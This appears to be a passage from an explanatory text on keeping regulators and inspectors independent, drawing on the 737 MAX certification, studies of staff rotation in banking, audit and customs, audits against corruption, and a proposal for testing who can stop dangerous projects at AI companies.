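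The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can fly it. It has long let private engineers do some of the checking. Since 2009 Boeing has run an internal unit for this purpose. The unit's members are Boeing employees, but they act for the FAA when they approve a design. At the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of around 40 people oversaw them.

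The MAX carried new software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing originally designed the MCAS software to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time it activated, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights in 2016. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. In a second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021), the inspector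 general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA had a veto over the aircraft but lacked the information to use it effectively.

The members of Boeing's unit were in a position to know more, but some of them felt unable to speak freely. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, describes an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the unit's members who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure at times, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The report also describes a 2013 meeting where Boeing staff discussed the risk that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and pilot training. One employee who acted for the FAA agreed with the plan to avoid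 that description outside the company.

Deception is another explanation for what went wrong, alongside dependence. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the two. A well-staffed regulator can also be lied to, but it would have had a better chance of catching the lie because its own engineers would have been working through the safety assessment.

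Lack of information also does not explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying in the five months between the crashes, while Boeing rewrote the software. In December 2018 the agency's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer around 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The House committee thought the FAA too deferential to Boeing and cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after the company objected. But the managers may have believed that new instructions to pilots would keep passengers safe until the fix was ready. In that case the decision was a bad misjudgement but not evidence of capture.

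Although some people blamed delegation, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. Flying had become much safer during the decades in which the FAA used delegation. Investigators examined the MAX because two of them had crashed, and we know how delegation failed in that case. But nobody has studied the delegated approvals that caused no trouble as thoroughly, so we don't know how often delegation fails.

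Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA a say over who joins a manufacturer's unit, assigned FAA advisers to the unit's members, and introduced civil fines for company supervisors who interfere with the members' work. It also barred the FAA from delegating certain safety findings until it had checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. That last provision did the most for the FAA's own capacity because it requires agency staff to do some of the analysis themselves.

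The members still depend on Boeing for their living. An expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made interference harder. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines who loses work first in a downturn.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years, starting in June. That September it also began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some newly built 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA had taken this task back for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so issuing them doesn't involve the kind of judgement that went wrong with MCAS. Alternating weeks keeps FAA inspectors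 in practice and lets the agency compare its own findings with Boeing's.

### Which cases need dependence to explain them?

The bargain view explains Gujarat just as well as dependence does. Auditors and factory managers said that a factory could buy a report. The auditors had not lost the skill to measure pollution, since an audit firm that hid violations at one factory reported them at another. In this market, selling leniency to factories and depending on them for income are much the same, and taking the choice of auditor away from the factory addresses both.

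A bargain over future jobs explains the patent examiners' leniency better than the patent office's dependence on law firms does. Leniency varied with each examiner's own job prospects and grew when firms were hiring. If the office as a whole had come to rely on the firms, examiners who planned to stay should have favoured them too. Tabakovic and Wollmann did not show that firms prefer to hire lenient examiners, so the evidence covers only half of the bargain, but examiners' belief that firms do may be enough to explain the leniency.

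The drug fees are a different sort of bargain. The industry, the FDA and Congress negotiated them in public, and the companies openly paid for faster reviews. To show that reliance on fees also makes the FDA lenient, researchers would need to find a period when the share of funding from fees rose but review deadlines stayed the same, and then count the drugs that should not have been approved.

Of the four cases, only the 737 MAX is hard to explain without dependence. FAA engineers lacked a figure that Boeing's engineers had, and they had left Boeing to do much of the work that would have revealed it. The investigations did not find that FAA engineers took money or jobs in return for certifying the aircraft. A bargain may explain why some of Boeing's delegates kept quiet, since the company paid their salaries, but the FAA had too few of its own people who could have found the problem without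 them.

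## Does rotating personnel protect independence?

In 1998 the German federal government issued an anti-corruption directive that called for regular rotation of staff in sensitive jobs. Some banks move their loan officers between borrowers, and many countries limit how long one audit partner may lead the same company's audits.

Moving inspectors between plants could protect an inspectorate's independence in three ways. It could end an inspector's private deal with the plant's owner. It could also replace an inspector who may have grown fond of the engineers he sees every week with one who is less reluctant to make trouble for them. Finally, the new inspector will read the old files and may find a fault that the first inspector missed or chose to overlook. Rotation might do one of these things well and the others badly, so each needs its own evidence.

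### Breaking up private deals

Bribes are hard to count, and governments usually introduce rotation after a scandal, when officials are being careful anyway. In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) therefore tested rotation in a laboratory in Bonn. The participants, mostly students, played firms and public officials, and their instructions never mentioned bribery.

In each round, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official between 1 and 9 talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount offered, and both players ran a 0.3 per cent risk of losing all their earnings and leaving the game. She then made an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, or a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and her only 30. A manipulated decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers.

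Suppose the firm offers 6 talers. If the official accepts and favours the firm in return, each ends the round with 48 talers, 12 more than in an honest round without a bribe. But if she accepts and then decides honestly, she gets 54 and the firm gets only 28. A firm that expects this should offer nothing. If the two keep meeting, the prospect of further bribes can give her a reason to keep favouring the firm.

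Abbink compared pairs who stayed together for all 30 rounds with players whom the computer rematched every round without telling them who they were playing with.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Share of decisions manipulated | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation cut manipulated decisions by two-thirds. Firms offered less, and officials who received an offer were less likely to do what the firm wanted. Officials still manipulated one decision in seven, evidently because some people return favours even to strangers. If all the players were selfish, deals should have collapsed, because players could not expect to recognise each other again.

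The fixed-pair results came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to the different versions of the game. The game also rotated officials far more often than any government could, and a real plant can offset occasional moves with larger favours or the promise of a job. Every official in the game was equally competent, so the results show a benefit of rotation but not its drawbacks, which Abbink says include training, higher salaries for more versatile staff, and officials' unfamiliarity with their new work.

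Later experiments confirm the effect on officials more consistently than the effect on firms. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), officials had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour when they faced strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

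### Sending someone with fewer local ties

Anonymous players in a laboratory have no friendships or local loyalties to protect. American bank supervision gives some idea of what happens when an overseer with weaker local ties replaces one with stronger ties.

State-chartered banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since a 1994 law, the two have alternated examinations of many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Because the schedule determines which supervisor examines the bank, a bank in trouble cannot choose the more lenient one.

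Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal agencies made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and 69 per cent of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State agencies made 55 per cent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit.

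Under this system the agencies rotate, but an individual examiner may return to the same bank for years, so the study cannot show whether examiners become more lenient as they get to know a bank. It does show that leniency can be characteristic of an agency and persist through many rotations.

State agencies were more lenient relative to federal ones when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around half, as we would expect if state officials worried about local jobs and lending. The gap was also wider in states that spent less of their budgets on training and had fewer experienced examiners.

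Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks to get jobs. State agencies were more lenient where fewer of their examiners later moved into finance. But the researchers also used this figure, taken from online CVs, as a sign of the examiners' skill. An agency could have both skilled examiners and examiners who hoped for a bank job, and this measure would not separate the two.

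The agencies' income may matter too. State supervisors charge banks fees that rise with their assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge these banks nothing for examinations. The gap in ratings was about 30 per cent wider for banks that were one standard deviation larger. Dependence on fees could explain this, but so could the fact that large banks employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch to a national charter.

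Before the new system, federal and state examiners had both overseen these banks in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks with similar ones whose supervision had not changed, and found that ratings became more lenient once the agencies began to alternate. Rotation removes strict overseers as well as lenient ones. If an inspectorate has two inspectors alternate instead of visiting together, it may save money, but the stricter one will visit the plant half as often.

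The banks also knew roughly when the federal examiners were coming, and they began to adjust their reported profits and bad loans in the two quarters before the examiners arrived. Plant managers who know that an unfamiliar inspector will come in September can tidy up in August, so a fixed timetable works better alongside unannounced visits.

### The successor who opens the files

An inspector who approved a restart in March has reason to hope that nobody finds a fault in June, even if he has no friends at the plant and wants nothing from it. A fault would suggest he had done his job badly. This motive fits neither the dependence view nor the bargain view, but it can produce the same false approvals.

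Loan officers face a similar conflict when they recommend a loan and then have to report on whether the borrower is likely to repay. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina and the 1,248 small and medium-sized companies they handled. Every month, the officers rated each company's risk, with 1 as the lowest. The bank recommended that no officer handle the same company for more than three years.

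This rule made the timing of a move fairly predictable. The monthly chance that an officer would stop handling a given company was below 5 per cent for the first two and a half years, then rose above 15 per cent as the third anniversary approached. Because officers had started with different companies at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of an approaching move from general changes in the economy. They also compared each rating with those that other banks gave the same company in the same month.

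Near the end of an officer's second year with a company, her ratings no longer distinguished good borrowers from bad ones. Companies she rated 2 were no more likely to default within a year than those she rated 1, once the researchers accounted for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, with a move imminent, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1. The ratings had also been too optimistic, and by then that bias had disappeared.

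The same improvement appeared among officers the bank ended up leaving in place, so the prospect of a move was enough to produce it. Computer-generated ratings based on accounts and repayment records showed no such pattern. This suggests that the officers had known about the problems earlier and kept quiet.

The effects on their careers explain why they might have done so. An officer who downgraded a company in her third year with it later managed about 15 per cent fewer companies. If she didn't report the problem and her successor did, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor's career did not suffer if she reported bad news in her first six months, when nobody could blame her for it.

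Officers admitted most problems before they left, and downgrades were ten times as likely in the third year as after the handover. An organisation that judged rotation by how many old faults the newcomers found would badly underestimate it, because the main benefit comes from what people disclose when they know a newcomer is coming.

The prospect of being replaced deters an official from misconduct only if the successor can prove what the official did. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) studies one-year crop loans at a state-owned Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The borrowers were farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes. Officers had to judge from conversation and local reputation whether a farmer would repay, and nobody could easily check later how carefully they had done so.

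Here an approaching move made officers' lending worse. Loans an officer made in the last six months of her expected posting were 10 per cent more likely to default than her earlier loans. The figure was 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the last month. These loans would fall due after she had left, so the bank could not tell whether to blame a default on her choice of borrower or on her successor's collection efforts.

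Loans also did worse when a move was due but the officer stayed, so disruption from the handover does not fully explain this. Officers seem to have taken less care over loans they expected to leave behind. But when the bank did have a record, officers behaved as they had in Argentina. Towards the end of a posting, they became less willing to lend to farmers with past defaults, which a successor could see at once.

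Most inspections leave behind some information that a successor can check, such as a logged pressure reading that she can compare with the limit in the licence, and some that she cannot, such as her predecessor's impression that the maintenance manager was honest. Inspectors who expect to move may become more careful about the checkable information and less careful about the rest. The inspectorate can make more of the information checkable by having inspectors record readings, photographs and their reasons at the time. These records are less useful if the plant produced the readings and could have altered them.

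### Company audits after Enron

Companies pay their own auditors. In 2001 Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt. Prosecutors charged its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with obstructing justice by destroying documents from the audit. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the partner who leads a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it to step aside after five years.

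The law left companies free to keep the same audit firm. A new partner has no personal history with the client, but she works for a firm that still wants its fee and may have approved last year's accounts. A new firm would not have approved those accounts, but it would have to learn the business from the beginning and would soon want to keep the client too. The European Union accepted these drawbacks in 2014, when it passed a law requiring listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms, normally after ten years. Few other places have passed such a law.

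The best evidence in favour of rotating partners comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, draws on unusual data on the corrections that auditors required companies to make to their draft accounts. Corrections were significantly more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The magazine Accounting and Business (2018) reports that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation.

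The increase in the outgoing partner's last year resembles the behaviour of the Argentine loan officers. If rotation helped only by breaking ties, we would expect no change until the new partner arrived. But a partner who knows a colleague will soon go through the file has a reason to correct it first.

American data are less encouraging. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, used confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. The sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor, an accounting trade publication. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

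All the partners in this study worked under the five-year rule. Audits might have deteriorated if partners had stayed for fifteen years or had not expected a successor. The results therefore give little support for shortening the limit, but they don't show that abolishing it would be safe.

After a change of partner, audit hours rose and fees fell, though this pattern later reversed. Audit firms also prepared for the change by having the future partner "shadow" the current one. Shadowing preserves knowledge about the client, but the new partner may also adopt some of the assumptions of the person she is meant to check. Gipper and colleagues found that changes of audit firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than scheduled rotation, and more likely to affect quality. But those changes often happen for specific reasons, such as a dispute over the accounts, so they are a poor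 test of what compulsory firm rotation would do.

Differences in law and competition may partly explain why the Chinese and American results disagree. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies. Audits improved in the three years after a change of partner, most of all in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. They did not improve where the law was more developed or a few large firms dominated the market. The United States has strong courts and a few dominant audit firms, so on this evidence we should not expect rotating partners to help much there.

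Partners may also return to old clients. China allows this after two years away, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that partners who returned treated their former clients more favourably. A two-year gap does little to discourage a partner and client who are willing to wait. If they value next year's favours at 95 per cent of this year's, the gap reduces the value of all later favours by only about 10 per cent.

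### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at the country's operating nuclear power plants. The inspectors work at their plant every day and usually live nearby. The commission has traditionally limited a posting at any one site to seven years.

The main argument for a longer limit is that inspectors become more skilled as they get to know a site. A reactor site has thousands of components and its own history of repairs, and an inspector who has watched several refuelling shutdowns will notice when something is odd about the next one. Compulsory moves can also discourage good candidates, especially those whose partners have jobs or whose children are at school. If everyone served the full term, one post in seven would change hands each year under a seven-year limit, and one in ten under a ten-year limit. Many inspectors leave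 earlier, so the actual reduction in turnover would be smaller.

The case against a longer limit is that a resident inspector has unusually close contact with the people he oversees. After eight years, he may know the shift supervisor as a neighbour and remember approving the repair that now looks doubtful. A longer limit would also delay a successor's review of his work. But the commission sends outside specialist teams to inspect each plant, so the successor isn't the only person who might expose a mistake.

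Those teams could help settle the argument. If residents lose their independence with time, the outside teams should find more overlooked faults at plants where the resident has served six or seven years than at plants where the resident has served three. If they find fewer, the skill residents gain probably outweighs whatever independence they lose, and the commission could try a longer limit at a few sites.

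### How long should a posting last?

An example with invented figures makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that inspectors recognise half of all faulty requests in their first year at a plant and improve quickly at first, then slowly. They refuse every faulty request they recognise in the first year but become less willing to refuse as they settle in. The share of faulty requests they stop is the share they recognise multiplied by the share of those they refuse.

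| Year at the plant | Share recognised | Share of those refused | Share stopped that year | Average for a posting that ends after this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.680 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.610 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.479 | 0.584 |

A three-year posting is best, with an average of 0.615. One-year postings are the worst in the table, even though every inspector is fearless, because the plant's inspector is always a beginner.

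A three-year posting has only a tiny advantage over a four-year one, and that comparison leaves out what happens during a handover. If more than 6 per cent of a year's faulty requests slip through each time one inspector replaces another, the four-year posting does better. An inspectorate that could not fill vacancies promptly would soon reach that level.

The result depends even more on whether inspectors become less willing to refuse. If they kept refusing every faulty request they recognised, inspectors on three-year postings would stop an average of 67 per cent of faulty requests and those on five-year postings 74 per cent, and the inspectorate would want to keep them even longer. Supporters of closeness would expect something like this, and it is consistent with Gipper and colleagues' finding that audit quality held steady for five years. The Argentine ratings, by contrast, had become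 uninformative by the end of the second year. There is no reason to expect the same posting length to be ideal for banks, audits and chemical plants.

The table also leaves out the effect of an approaching successor, which could make the last year of any posting better than it appears. An inspectorate could get some of that benefit without moving anyone by having an inspector from another plant review a random sample of files every year.

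### Who decides who moves

Rotation gives power to whoever controls the postings. A minister who cannot dismiss an inspector or cut his pay may still be able to send him to a remote plant, away from his family, the week after a refusal the minister disliked. A fixed salary, which Hamilton advocated for judges, would not protect the inspector from such a transfer.

*Traveling Agents* (Iyer and Mani, 2012) examines senior civil servants in India, whom state politicians can transfer but not easily dismiss. Politicians used frequent transfers between more and less important posts to control these officers. Highly skilled officers faced fewer political transfers, and officers could secure important posts either through skill or by belonging to a caste that supported the governing party. Most of them ran government programmes and were not strictly overseers, but an inspector who could be transferred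 out of a good post would have the same reason to please the minister.

The overseen party may also influence who is assigned to oversee it. Before Enron collapsed, Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen removed him from work on Enron matters after the company complained. In personnel records, such a removal can look the same as routine rotation.

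Customs services rotate staff because the sums at stake are large. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, cites estimates that corruption costs some developing countries 30 per cent or more of their customs revenue. Madagascar's main port tried a related safeguard. A computer was supposed to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random, so that an importer's agent would not know whom to bribe.

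*Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) checked whether the assignments were really random. Suppose ten inspectors share the work and one agent files 100 declarations. Each inspector should receive about 10, so if one receives 40, somebody has almost certainly interfered. The researchers found such patterns. The suspicious declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. A few inspectors and agents accounted for most of the losses, which came to about 3 per cent of the taxes collected.

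When an outside party took over the assignments, the old form of manipulation stopped working, but a new one appeared. The port was rotating cases rather than people, but rotating people has the same weakness. A rule that moves every inspector after three years leaves less room for abuse than letting a manager decide. Exceptions to the rule need particular attention, and someone outside the inspectorate could compare the dates of early transfers with the dates of major refusals.

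### What the newcomer inherits

Even a rotation policy carried out in good faith would have done little to improve oversight of the 737 MAX, because new engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration would have relied on Boeing just as much. A newcomer might have asked better questions about the flight-control software, but would have known less about the aircraft than their predecessor.

A new inspector at the chemical plant likewise inherits the inspectorate's budget, data and tools. Someone has to explain the control system to her, and if only people who work for the plant can do that, their explanation will shape how she reads the gauges from then on.

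Frequent rotation can even deepen the dependence. If the plant's engineers stay for twenty years and its inspectors for three, the engineers become the only people who remember why the inspectorate imposed a particular pressure limit. They could tell each new inspector that her predecessor had agreed to relax it. The inspectorate can guard against this by keeping good records, overlapping inspectors' postings by a few weeks, and training newcomers itself before they meet the engineers.

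Those measures preserve what inspectors already know, but they cannot supply data that only the plant has. Suppose the plant's control of the readings means that inspectors recognise only half as many faults in each year of a posting as in the worked example. The best posting length is still three years, but inspectors now stop only about 31 per cent of faulty requests. An inspectorate with its own instruments would stop 50 per cent even if it sent a new beginner every year.

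## Does monitoring the overseers work?

A ministry that monitors its inspectorate may be looking for hidden acts, such as an inspector taking a bribe to ignore a cracked valve, or for dependence, such as inspectors who can no longer test a valve without the plant's help. Monitoring for hidden acts works through the threat of punishment, and economists have tested it in large field studies. Monitoring for dependence needs other methods, because an inspectorate can become dependent without anyone doing anything wrong. There is much less evidence about how well those methods work.

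### Deterring hidden acts

An official who cares only about his own gain will stay honest if

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty > gain from the act

If a bribe is worth £10,000 to an overseer and the penalty would cost him £50,000, the chance of a penalty has to be above 20 per cent to deter him. Frequent checks alone may not achieve that. If an auditor opens half of the files, recognises half of the corrupt approvals in them and can prove half of those, the chance of a penalty is 12.5 per cent, and the bribe is still worth taking.

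If auditors are corrupt too, extra audits might only give them a share of the takings, as Olken (2007) points out in *Monitoring Corruption*. He tested whether audits work despite this risk in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads of sand, rock and gravel with government money. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit by the government's audit agency. In randomly chosen subdistricts, villages learned before construction began that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

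To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. They used local prices and wages to estimate the road's cost, then compared that with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost during construction, so the team built four short roads of its own to measure normal losses.

In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain. If audits made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the gap was 9.1 percentage points, which would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time. In one version of the analysis, the gap for roads alone shrank to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance, but that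 version effectively discarded about a quarter of the groups he was comparing. The result that included smaller works held up in every version.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts, which do not prove theft. A penalty was still far less likely than an audit. Officials may also have switched to favours that the auditors did not check. Guaranteeing an audit made relatives of the project's head about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

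Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller's office has picked municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. For the corruption figure, they compared municipalities in the same lottery that had been audited before with those that had not. Both groups had faced the same chance of selection, so the new audit should not have affected them differently.

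Fear of legal trouble explains 72 per cent of the fall in corruption, according to a model that Avis and colleagues fitted to the data. The rest of their evidence also supports this explanation. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional audited neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent. In municipalities without local media, neighbours' audits had no detectable effect, presumably because mayors were less likely to hear about them.

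Deterrence can wear off. Avis and colleagues describe research from Puerto Rico, where audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement disappeared in later rounds. They point out that Brazilian mayors could not predict a random audit.

Both studies are about officials who spend public money, not inspectors. The same logic should apply to an inspector who sells approvals, but a corrupt approval may be harder to prove than a missing layer of gravel. Repeat checks were part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

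### When there is nobody to punish

The Brazilian audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or badly stored medical equipment. We would expect this if punishment mainly discourages things people choose to do, such as stealing, because the threat of prison doesn't teach a mayor's staff how to store equipment properly.

An inspectorate that gave up its own pressure tests to save two salaries has broken no rule, so even an audit that was certain to detect any offence would find none. The auditor could read every file and find a signature and a technical report from the plant, but no sign of a gift.

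The ministry could punish wrong approvals whatever their cause. This might work on an inspector who sees a fault but fears that the engineers will stop answering his questions, because a large enough penalty would outweigh that fear. But an inspector who cannot recognise the fault might respond by refusing sound requests along with faulty ones, or by asking the engineers for even more reassurance before he signs.

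Lack of time can have a similar effect to lack of skill. An inspector with forty restarts to approve in a week has a strong reason to take the engineers' word for most of them. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models an official who leans toward one answer and has to work to find out whether it is right. His superior can reduce his workload, dismiss him, or use resources to verify his decisions. In the model, promising a lighter future workload is always useful, even when verification takes few resources, and it reduces how much verification is needed.

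### Measuring dependence

A monitor looking for dependence can measure several things without accusing anyone. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Result at the inspectorate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evidence that the overseer produces itself | 90 of every 100 readings | The other ten may decide every case |
| Time it could work without the overseen party | Eighteen months without the plant's money, two days without its data | Estimates may be too optimistic if nobody has tried it |
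| Decisions changed after a challenge | 12 of 50 requests altered after inspectors objected | The changes may be trivial |
| Results on test cases with a known answer | 19 of 20 faulty requests refused | Inspectors may know which cases are tests |

The share of evidence is the easiest measure to calculate and probably the easiest to misread. If inspectors can do nine of the ten checks for every restart, but only the plant can supply the tenth, a pressure reading, they can't independently approve any restart. The monitor should therefore also count how many decisions the inspectors could have made alone.

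The shortest survival time matters most, because eighteen months of funding is little help to inspectors who need the plant's monitoring platform every day. The inspectorate could find out how long it would last without the platform by working without it for one week each year. This would take some time, but it would also give the inspectors practice with their own instruments.

Counting the requests that inspectors changed shows influence that counting refusals alone would miss. If the plant applies to raise its pressure by 12 per cent, and the inspectors object and approve 3 per cent instead, the records show an approval, although the inspectors blocked most of the increase. The monitor should also count objections that inspectors withdrew after the plant complained, because twelve altered requests in a year are weaker evidence of independence if the inspectors also backed down thirty times.

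### Why refusals are a poor warning sign

Refusals are easier to count than any of these, but a small inspectorate makes too few decisions for the count to mean much. Suppose it decides 50 requests a year and normally refuses 10 per cent of them. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *k* refusals is

C(50, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(50 − *k*)

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests from 50. The chance is 0.5 per cent for no refusals, 2.9 per cent for one and 7.8 per cent for two. So even if nothing has changed, the inspectorate will refuse two or fewer requests in about 11 per cent of years, or one year in nine.

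Suppose the refusal rate really has halved to 5 per cent. The inspectorate would still refuse three or more requests in 46 per cent of years, so a monitor who waited for a year with two or fewer refusals would often miss the change. Five years of data would make it easier to detect. At the normal rate, the inspectorate would refuse about 25 of 250 requests over that period, and 16 or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. At the halved rate, it would refuse 16 or fewer about 87 per cent of the time, but the problem would have lasted five years before the monitor had this evidence.

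Test cases can reveal the same decline much faster. Suppose a monitor gives the inspectors 20 requests that he knows are faulty, and they normally miss 5 per cent of such requests. They would miss six or more by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. The next table compares the two warning signs when inspectors begin to block only half as many faulty requests as before.

| Warning sign | Chance if nothing has changed | Chance if inspectors stop half as many faulty requests |
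|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer refusals among 50 real requests | 11% | 54% |
| Six or more misses among 20 faulty test cases | 0.03% | 99% |

The test cases work better than the real requests because all of them are faulty, while only about five of the real requests are. If the monitor chooses the test cases carefully, their difficulty also stays the same, so improvement at the plant cannot explain a worse result.

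Twenty cases are still too few to catch the start of a slow decline. If the inspectors' error rate doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, they would miss six or more of the twenty only about 1 per cent of the time. A monitor who wants an early warning needs more cases each year or must combine several years' results.

Government agencies already use tests of this sort. American airport security staff sometimes see an image of a bomb that their own agency has superimposed on the X-ray screen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, has run covert operations to expose weaknesses at agencies including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

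A monitor could test the plant inspectorate with old requests whose faults came to light later, changing the names and dates. If inspectors know they are being tested, the test measures only whether they recognise faults, because refusing an imaginary request upsets nobody. If they believe the request is real, the test also measures whether they are willing to refuse it. Inspectors who do well on announced tests but badly on disguised ones probably need protection from the plant more than they need training.

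### Testing the power to stop

An overseer may also have a power that it has never used. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to expose such powers at companies that build advanced AI. Each company would publish who can stop a dangerous project and show that this person has used the power or tested it under independent observation. If neither has happened, the company would say so, and the power would count as only a claim until it is used or tested.

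At the chemical plant, an inspector might order a shutdown during a planned maintenance week while an outside observer records how the plant responds. The drill could reveal that the order needs a manager's password, or that nobody in the control room knows whose instructions to follow. A successful drill would show that the inspector can shut down the plant, but it would be weaker evidence that the inspector would do so in a busy month, when a shutdown would cost the owner millions.

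Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the most severe. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, which they do not treat as a score. Many stops might mean that the supervisor is alert, or that the company keeps proposing bad projects.

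One proposal judges a supervisor's independence by who can fire them and who pays their pension. Members of the body that would judge the companies' answers would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove them. Contributors would pay into a shared fund, with none supplying more than 20 per cent, and the body would need two years' funding in place before it published its first judgement.

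Under that limit, one angry contributor could withdraw at most a fifth of the money. But if every contributor is a company that wants lenient judgements, they could threaten to leave together, and the body would be in much the same position as if it had a single funder. The proposal lets investors contribute as well as AI companies, which helps only if the investors want something different from the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a supervisor would still rely on a company for access and expertise, and aim to make this dependence smaller and easier to see.

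The proposals are untested. The paper lists fifty older safeguards, from football referees to two-key missile launches, but presents them as illustrations rather than as evidence that they would work for AI. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest the paper discloses.

### Who monitors the monitor?

If inspectors need a monitor, the monitor may need one too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007). The Roman poet Juvenal joked that it was pointless to set guards over wives, because nobody could trust the guards. Plato thought it absurd that the guardians of a city should need oversight at all. Rosenbacke and colleagues side with Juvenal and conclude that the chain of checkers never ends.

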